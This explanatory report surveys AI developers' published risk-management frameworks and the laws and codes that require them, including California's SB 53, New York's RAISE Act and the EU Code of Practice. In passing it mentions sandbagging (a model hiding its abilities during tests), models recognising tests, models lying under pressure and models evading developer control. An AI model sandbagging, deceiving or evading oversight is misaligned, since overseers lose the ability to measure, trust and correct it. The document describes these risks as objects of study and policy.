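# Published risk-management frameworks for AI systems

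## What a risk-management framework for AI is

A risk-management framework for AI is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it looks for, tests for and reduces serious risks in its models, and who decides whether a model goes ahead. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists several more names for such documents. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The frameworks' common aim is to keep the risks of developing and releasing such models at an acceptable level, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. The risk-management terms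 come from older fields of safety engineering, where they have fairly exact meanings.

### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. A *hazard* is an event or activity that could cause harm, in this case an answer with too high a dose. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, from a night of nausea to liver failure. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is. Risk managers use the word as a synonym for probability, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out, but it has a different meaning in statistics. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines *risk* as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A *safeguard* is a protective measure,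 such as an instruction to the model to ask for the child's weight first, or a filter that checks every dose against a medical table.

Some invented numbers show how the terms fit together. Suppose parents ask this question ten million times a year, one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, and one parent in a hundred acts on such an answer without reading the bottle. That makes ten overdoses a year. A filter that catches nine in ten bad answers reduces this to one overdose a year, which is the residual risk, meaning what remains with the safeguard in place. The hazard is still there because the model produces as many bad answers as before. The risk also depends on how many parents read the bottle, which has nothing to do with the model.

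The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for writers of safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. If a child were poisoned and the parent sued, a company using ISO 31000 could list only the lawsuit as a risk, whereas under Guide 51 it would have to list the harm to the child. Ziosi and colleagues keep the overall structure of ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51's definition. The developers' frameworks are also easiest to read in that sense, because they are about harm to the public.

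### The cycle, and NIST's version of it

Other industries manage risk in a loop. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 2005 review of practice across industries, which found five steps that most of them share: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. The framework rearranges these into four for AI. A developer identifies risks, analyses them against a limit it has set, treats them with safeguards, and governs the process by setting out who decides and who checks. Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same four steps and draw governance at the centre of the circle because the other steps depend on it.

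The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work similarly. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of a voluntary framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is now revising this first version. Campos and colleagues match the steps to the functions as follows. The last column applies them to the paracetamol case.

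| Step in the cycle | NIST function | What the developer does | In the paracetamol case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Map | Finds what could go wrong, for whom and by what route | Notices that parents ask for doses and that the model sometimes confuses two strengths of syrup |
| Analyse | Measure | Estimates probability and severity and compares them with the limit | Tests thousands of dosing questions and counts the dangerous answers |
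| Treat | Manage | Chooses safeguards, applies them and watches whether they work | Adds the filter and reviews reports of bad answers |
| Govern | Govern | Assigns responsibility, decisions and checks | Names the person who can hold back the release |

NIST says that the functions in its framework are not a checklist and need not run in a fixed order, though it expects most users to put governance in place and then start with mapping. By the end of mapping, an organisation should understand enough to make a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system at all. Many accounts of AI safety place that decision later. NIST also tells users to document the risks they cannot measure, which is useful because a risk without a test can otherwise be overlooked.

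The frameworks also differ on the stage at which an organisation should set its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept. ISO 31000 has organisations set it before they identify any risks, NIST places it under mapping, and Campos and colleagues put it at the start of analysis, because the unit depends on the danger (money lost for cyberattacks, lives for biological weapons). All three have the organisation set its tolerance before it measures the risk, which matters more than the stage they assign it to. A company that waits for its test results can always pick a limit that its model meets.

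### Four documents that are not frameworks

Developers publish a good deal else about safety, and readers easily take some of it for a framework.

A system card is a developer's report on one model and its testing, published at or near release. OpenAI (2023), an update for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, mentions system cards for GPT-4 and two versions of the company's image generator DALL-E, all from before it had finished preparing its framework. A framework differs from a card in that the developer commits in advance to what it will do if a model reaches a certain level, rather than only reporting what it found. Without a framework, readers of a card can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

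A usage policy sets rules for customers. A company can forbid people to use its assistant to plan a poisoning, and can close the accounts of those it catches trying. A risk-management framework has to deal with people who break these rules without being caught.

A specification of model behaviour describes how the developer intends the model to act in various situations, and the developer's staff use it in training and testing. For the parent's question, it might require the model to ask for the child's weight before giving any figure. Because the specification describes only intended behaviour, a risk assessment also has to allow for the model departing from it, or for someone stealing a copy of the model and retraining it.

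OpenAI's update mentions SOC 2 Type 2, an outside audit of how a company protects the systems and data in its care. The audit doesn't assess what the model can do, so a company could pass even if its assistant gave potentially lethal answers. Security audits and risk-management frameworks still overlap somewhat. METR found that eleven of twelve published frameworks include measures to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities without the safeguards around them.

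All four are part of the cycle. Bengio and colleagues list usage policies and behaviour specifications among the ways to reduce risk, and system cards among the tools of governance. A framework adds the plan that connects them, which sets out the test to run for each danger and the measure to take for each result.

### The model and the assistant

In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is an AI system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The distinction matters throughout this report because most developers write their frameworks for models and set their thresholds by what a model can do.

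These frameworks focus on the model because one model can underlie thousands of products, many of which other companies build and the developer never sees. A dangerous ability in the model is a danger in all of them. The ability also exists before any product does. Staff may use a new model inside the company for months, and a thief who stole the weights could use the model without any product.

The drawback is that much of what makes an assistant safe or unsafe lies outside the model. In the paracetamol case, the filter, the instruction to ask for the child's weight, the memory of an earlier conversation about the same child and the web page that the assistant consulted all belong to the system. Tools can also add abilities that the model alone lacks. Ziosi and colleagues count the boundary between model and system among the field's open problems, because no standard method exists for listing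 the parts of such a product or for dividing responsibility where they meet, and they expect blind spots there. A few developers partly take the system into account. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context and adapts its safeguards to the use.

The parent's question would also fall outside most frameworks because wrong doses would not count as an extreme risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reserves frameworks for extreme risks, meaning severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It adds that such harms may be sudden or irreversible. Wrong doses harm one family at a time and lead to complaints that a company can act on, and the Forum says developers handle such problems under their broader safety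 policies. That division is sensible if those policies are good. But at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, so small harms can add up to a large total even if none counts as extreme.

### From a proposal to the Seoul commitments

The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. The paper proposed that a developer should specify what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. It also proposed that outsiders should be able to verify that the company keeps its commitments, and that the company should not change them hastily or in secret.

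According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, Anthropic published the first such policy that same month, with four "AI Safety Levels". OpenAI announced its plan in October and released a beta version in December. It deliberately avoided METR's term because "scaling" means training larger models with more computing power, and OpenAI argued that capability can jump without a great increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, which supports OpenAI's argument.

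In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs. The other thirteen, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish theirs by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. The Seoul promise was voluntary, but California has since legally required large developers to publish frameworks.

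### Planning for abilities that do not yet exist

Nuclear power and aviation have decades of failure records, and their safety rules owe a great deal to past accidents. Engineers in these industries can look up how often a type of part, such as a cooling pump, has failed, and use those records to model disasters that have never happened. A developer assessing whether its next AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon has no comparable record, and nobody can fully predict a model's abilities before training. The Frontier Model Forum adds that aviation safety is mostly about unintended failure, whereas AI developers worry a good deal about misuse, and attackers look for ways around obstacles.

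The first accident could kill thousands of people, or happen after copies of the model can no longer be recalled, so waiting for it would be a poor way to learn. Developers therefore write their commitments in an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, then the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. According to the Forum, this keeps developers from paying for safeguards too early or starting on them too late. Several companies acted on such commitments in 2025, adding safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

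The objection is that these frameworks rest on guesswork. A company may devote its effort to preventing a catastrophe that was never likely, and the Forum itself concedes that developers have limited evidence about how harm could occur and must be careful not to speculate too much. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, while delay can leave society exposed. The if-then form partly answers the objection because the burdensome measures are required only once a model has the ability in question. But this works only if tests detect the ability in time, and testing before release has become harder now that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

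The contrast with aviation is also less sharp than it was in 2023. Criminals and state-linked groups now use AI tools in real cyberattacks, so there are incidents to learn from, at least in that domain. But aviation has investigators who collect incidents and publish their findings, and Bengio and colleagues still cite the lack of incident reporting as one reason nobody can say how well AI developers' practices work.

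## What laws and standards require a framework to contain

A developer may include an element in its framework because a law requires it, a voluntary code the company signed includes it, or a standard recommends it. A state can sue a developer that omits an element its law requires. A company that omits an element of a code it signed has broken a promise, and the consequences depend on who oversees the code. A company that ignores a standard may lose a certificate or a customer. Several of these texts use the word "threshold", but some give developers much more freedom than others to define it.

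### California's SB 53

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to *California’s SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the law's opening findings, the legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

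The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, must have a framework. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report on each model and reporting serious incidents. A company that only builds a chatbot on another developer's model has no duties under the law, however many people use it.

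A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten things:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards according to the results
4. reviewing the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
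5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running the company so that staff actually carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

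Most of the list depends on the definition of *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

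The definition is narrower than it looks. Wrong paracetamol doses fall outside it because no single incident harms more than 50 people. It also seems to exclude an attack on a hospital network by a criminal who uses an assistant and directs it at each step, because the attack has meaningful human supervision. The definition would cover the same attack if the model carried it out by itself and the damage was large enough. Large-scale manipulation of voters is not on the list.

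The definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap. A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until someone was hurt.

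With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

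Only California's Attorney General can sue for a breach, and the penalty depends on severity, up to one million dollars per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework and a much smaller share for the largest. A developer can be fined for failing to publish a compliant framework, making misleading statements about risk, not reporting an incident, or not following its own framework. The enacted law does not require audits, though an earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to *SB 53*, a California Assembly committee analysis.

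### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires a framework to cover the same ten items.

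California and New York require frameworks to cover the same list of items, and another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls the required frameworks identical. The wording differs slightly, however. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each item, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each item. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation.

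New York will also have a stronger regulator than California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers will pay its costs. They must file a statement of ownership and contacts with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department can also adopt rules to implement the law, a broad power that California's responsible agency lacks. It could, for instance, try to specify how much detail on thresholds is enough.

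Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which borrows many of its main duties from the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its main addition is that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such an audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models in these states as everywhere else.

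The federal government could undo the state requirements. President Trump issued an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". His administration's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state laws on AI, including those that regulate its development. In April 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so overriding these laws would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. SB 53 has a clause under which it stops applying wherever federal law preempts it. American developers would still have to follow European rules for the models they offer in Europe.

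### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks specific to such models that could spread widely and seriously damage, for instance, public health, security or fundamental rights. The duty is binding, but most of the detail is in a code of practice from July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties and must show another way that they meet them.

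In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, but models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until 2027 to comply, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, published by the technology lawyers' association SCL. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with 20 billion dollars of revenue could be fined up to 600 million dollars, compared with one million dollars per violation in California.

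The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments. Commitment 1 requires each company that signs to create a framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. The framework must set out and justify the company's *risk tiers*, levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do, and outline the safeguards for each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. California's law does not require this forecast. The forecast is useful because security measures can take a long time to build, and a regulator can ask whether they will be ready.

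Commitment 2 requires every signatory to identify risks, including four that are mandatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from a list of examples that includes risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, the signatory must write scenarios of how the harm might happen. Commitment 3 requires the signatory to analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working through the route to harm, and estimating the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", rather than numbers. The signatory must keep collecting evidence after the model is released.

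Commitment 4, the strictest part, requires measurable tiers for the four named risks, including at least one tier for each risk that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its test results before a release, but does not forbid it to release a model after a bad result.

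Commitment 5 requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to break them. Commitment 6 requires the company to state which attackers its security is intended to keep out. These attackers must include a group roughly equal to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to a million euros. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

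The company must report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, before releasing it (Commitment 7). The report must justify the decision to go ahead and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results itself. Commitment 8 requires the company to assign responsibilities internally and to allocate people, money and computing power to risk work.

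Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody was injured. They have ten days if a model's involvement led to one person's death, so a fatal paracetamol dose could need a report in Europe but not in California. Under Commitment 10, companies keep detailed records for the AI Office and, where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports.

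### Standards and the White House accord

Standards contain many of the same elements but leave more of the choices to the company. NIST's framework, for instance, sets no limit that a system must meet. NIST's later guidance is more detailed. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) covers twelve risks, from help with weapons to confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests more than 200 actions. Its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to developers' own frameworks, with objectives such as measuring the risk of misuse, preventing model theft and dealing with the risk before release.

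ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole. It requires the organisation to assess and treat risks, provide resources, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The certificate applies to the management system and not to the danger of a particular model, so a company could hold one without having any threshold for biological weapons.

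These standards still have some legal effect in the United States, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. Neither law names a standard that developers must adopt.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty. The accord does not change companies' legal duties under SB 53 or the AI Act.

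### The elements side by side

The table compares the state laws, the EU Code and NIST's framework. Illinois appears only where it adds something.

| Element | California and New York (law) | EU Code (voluntary, backed by the AI Act) | NIST's framework (recommendation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model, loss of control; all above a fixed level of harm | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and any other systemic risks the company identifies | No fixed list |
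| Thresholds | A description of how the company defines and assesses them | Measurable tiers, with reasons and a safety margin | The company's own documented risk tolerance |
| Tests | A description of how the company assesses dangerous capabilities | State-of-the-art tests that bring out at least as much of the model's ability as a likely attacker could | Regular tests with documented methods |
| Safeguards | A description of how the company applies them after assessment | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attack | Plans for dealing with the most important risks first |
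| Security | A description of how the company protects unreleased weights | A stated class of attackers, with listed measures or equivalents | Assessment of security and resilience |
| Incident response | A description of the process; reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | A tracking process; first reports within 2 to 15 days | Plans for response and recovery |
| Outside review | A description of how the company uses third parties; Illinois adds an annual audit from 2028 | Independent testers, with exceptions for models no riskier than an earlier one and for failed searches | Independent assessors or staff who did not build the system |
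| Governance | A description of internal practices | Separate responsibilities for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Documented roles and accountable executives |
| Resources | No requirement | People, money, information and computing power appropriate to the risk | Consideration of the resources that risk work needs |
| Updating | Yearly review; changes and reasons published within 30 days | Assessment at least every 12 months, with a log of changes | Periodic review |

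### A framework that names everything and specifies nothing

Suppose a large developer publishes a one-page framework with one sentence on each of SB 53's ten items. In it, the company says that it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and regularly assesses its models against them, applies appropriate safeguards, consults outside experts where useful, and so on. The framework contains every element in the state laws' column of the table, even though none of its sentences includes a number, a named test or a job title.

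California's Attorney General could argue that the company has not published a compliant framework, because the law requires it to describe *how* it defines its thresholds and the company says only that it defines them. This seems a fair reading, but the law sets no minimum level of detail, so a judge might accept very little. The duty to publish test results may help the Attorney General more. When the company releases its next model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and it would be hard to do that honestly without revealing whether it had any thresholds.

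The clause that penalises a company for breaking its own framework does not prevent vagueness and may even encourage it. If a company promises to test its models every month, missing a month is a clear breach, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to test "regularly". Lawyers who want to limit the risk of a fine would probably recommend "regularly".

If the law's aim is transparency, there is a reasonable case for letting developers decide what their frameworks contain. The science of testing is young, so detailed rules could soon be out of date, and publication at least lets researchers and journalists see how little a framework contains. The case for letting developers also choose the level of detail is weaker, because outsiders can't compare two frameworks when both developers promise "appropriate safeguards".

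New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, would be in a better position because a one-sentence answer is hard to defend as a description "in detail", and the department could issue rules specifying what it expects. The company might answer that New York amended its law to match California's and that the extra words change little. In Illinois, the outcome would depend on what auditors check. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own framework could easily pass this one, since almost any conduct fits it, but one who also checks the framework against the law could object to the same omission as California's Attorney General.

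The EU's AI Office could object to far more if the company had signed the Code. It could object that the framework has no measurable tiers, no argument that they keep the risk acceptable, no forecast of when the next tier will be reached and no clear assignment of responsibility. Signatories must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the company could not claim that the missing details were a trade secret. If the company had not signed, the AI Office would have to argue from the more general duties in the AI Act. NIST could not object, because its framework is only advice, but a certifier could refuse an ISO 42001 certificate if the company had no working processes to implement its framework.

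A company can still meet the requirement for measurable tiers by setting a tier too high. For example, it could set its only biological tier at the point where a model guides complete beginners to a working pandemic virus in nine out of ten supervised trials. The company's model has probably not reached that tier, but a model well below it could still be extremely dangerous. The AI Office would then have to challenge the company's reasons for considering the tier low enough, and the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. SB 53 also leaves this open, because it specifies how severe a catastrophe must be but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material".

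## The frameworks developers have published and how they score

The laws and the EU Code give developers considerable discretion, and the frameworks differ in length, structure and purpose. Anthropic publishes a list of goals alongside its framework and a long risk report every few months. Other developers have published short texts in which they name a few dangers and promise to assess models for them. Two organisations have graded the frameworks, and neither gave any company top marks.

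### Anthropic

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Before 2026, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). These measures were grouped into sets called AI Safety Level Standards, and a model that reached certain thresholds needed a stricter set.

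Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed this. Anthropic had come to think that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone.

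Anthropic's policy compares its own plans with its recommendations for developers across four kinds of ability: helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping well-funded teams to develop new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automating research. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing filters, access controls and security, and expects them to meet its recommendation. Its plan and recommendation differ more for automated research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log and analyse all critical development work, pay for unconventional security research and test its models' behaviour systematically. It says that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced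 on its own.

A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap details the plan, listing goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, it covers every model the company has released by a given date, as well as any internal model that the company judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. For each route to harm, the report must give the evidence about the models, describe the safeguards and assess the residual risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally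 approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. Its assessment of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend, consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the last is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic then lists the argument's limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. One section contains Claude's own review of the assessment.

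*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the Roadmap and Risk Reports valuable for transparency but points out that they largely rely on self-reporting. The policy requires outside review of a report only if the Trust requests it or if two conditions are both met: the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research), and it leaves out so much that outside readers can't properly judge its conclusions.

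METR reviewed part of the August report with access to a private version and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic says it does not think this model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. The rule requiring outside review depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, so it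 is unclear whether review is now mandatory.

Anthropic publishes a reason for each revision of the policy, so readers can see what changed and judge the reason for themselves. In the 2024 revision, it extended the interval between rounds of evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. Anthropic said that the delay had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. This is plausible, but a company that found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same explanation.

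### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company has been revising it since August 2026. It tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

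OpenAI also lists research categories for dangers that it does not yet consider ready for thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the decision and can overrule the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove this power. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

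Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly, but its thresholds are called "critical capability levels". These are levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching such a level, so it has time to prepare. Once a model reaches one, the company works to protect the weights from theft and prevent misuse of the product. For misuse, it writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release.

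The third version of the framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a risk and expanded its coverage of misaligned AI and of models the company uses internally. The Future of Life Institute considers these changes progress, but says it's unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement.

### Meta and xAI

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta started with harmful scenarios, such as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, and then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk enough, the company would stop developing the model. Meta would not release a model that offered significant help without enabling the whole attack. The word "uniquely" considerably narrows the test for stopping development, since an attacker who could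 get the same help from a competitor's model would not need Meta's.

Meta has since published a fuller framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, it describes in more detail how the company identifies risks and models threats, and it covers loss of control, which the first framework did not.

xAI's framework from August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control. Unusually, it states some of its limits as scores on tests. One of these, for loss of control, measures how often a model lies under pressure. Most frameworks have no such numbers. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision on release. A failed test therefore need not have any consequence, and the institute calls the thresholds effectively non-binding.

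### Seven more frameworks and eight companies without one

The other seven frameworks in METR's December 2025 count come from companies with quite different businesses. The table describes the versions these companies published in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Document | Main dangers covered | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Screens models with benchmarks, assesses the stronger ones in depth and rates the risk from low to critical |
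| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Sets a critical threshold for each danger and requires safeguards before a model that reaches it can be released |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | The same weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; unlawful discrimination on a large scale | Scores a model by its capabilities, its use and how autonomously it acts |
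| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological weapons; cyberattacks | Matches abilities to four levels of safeguards and four levels of security |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use; harmful outputs in ordinary business use | Rates likelihood and severity in the customer's setting |
| Naver (South Korea) | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse | Assesses models every three months, or sooner if their ability has grown sixfold |
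| Magic (US start-up) | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattacks; automated AI research; self-replication; biological weapons | Starts full danger tests once a model passes half the tasks in a public coding benchmark |

Magic's rule takes little extra work to apply, because a start-up that builds coding models will run coding benchmarks anyway. But coding ability may be a poor guide to other dangers. A model could give useful advice on growing a virus while failing most of the programming tasks, and the rule would not yet require Magic to test it for biological risk.

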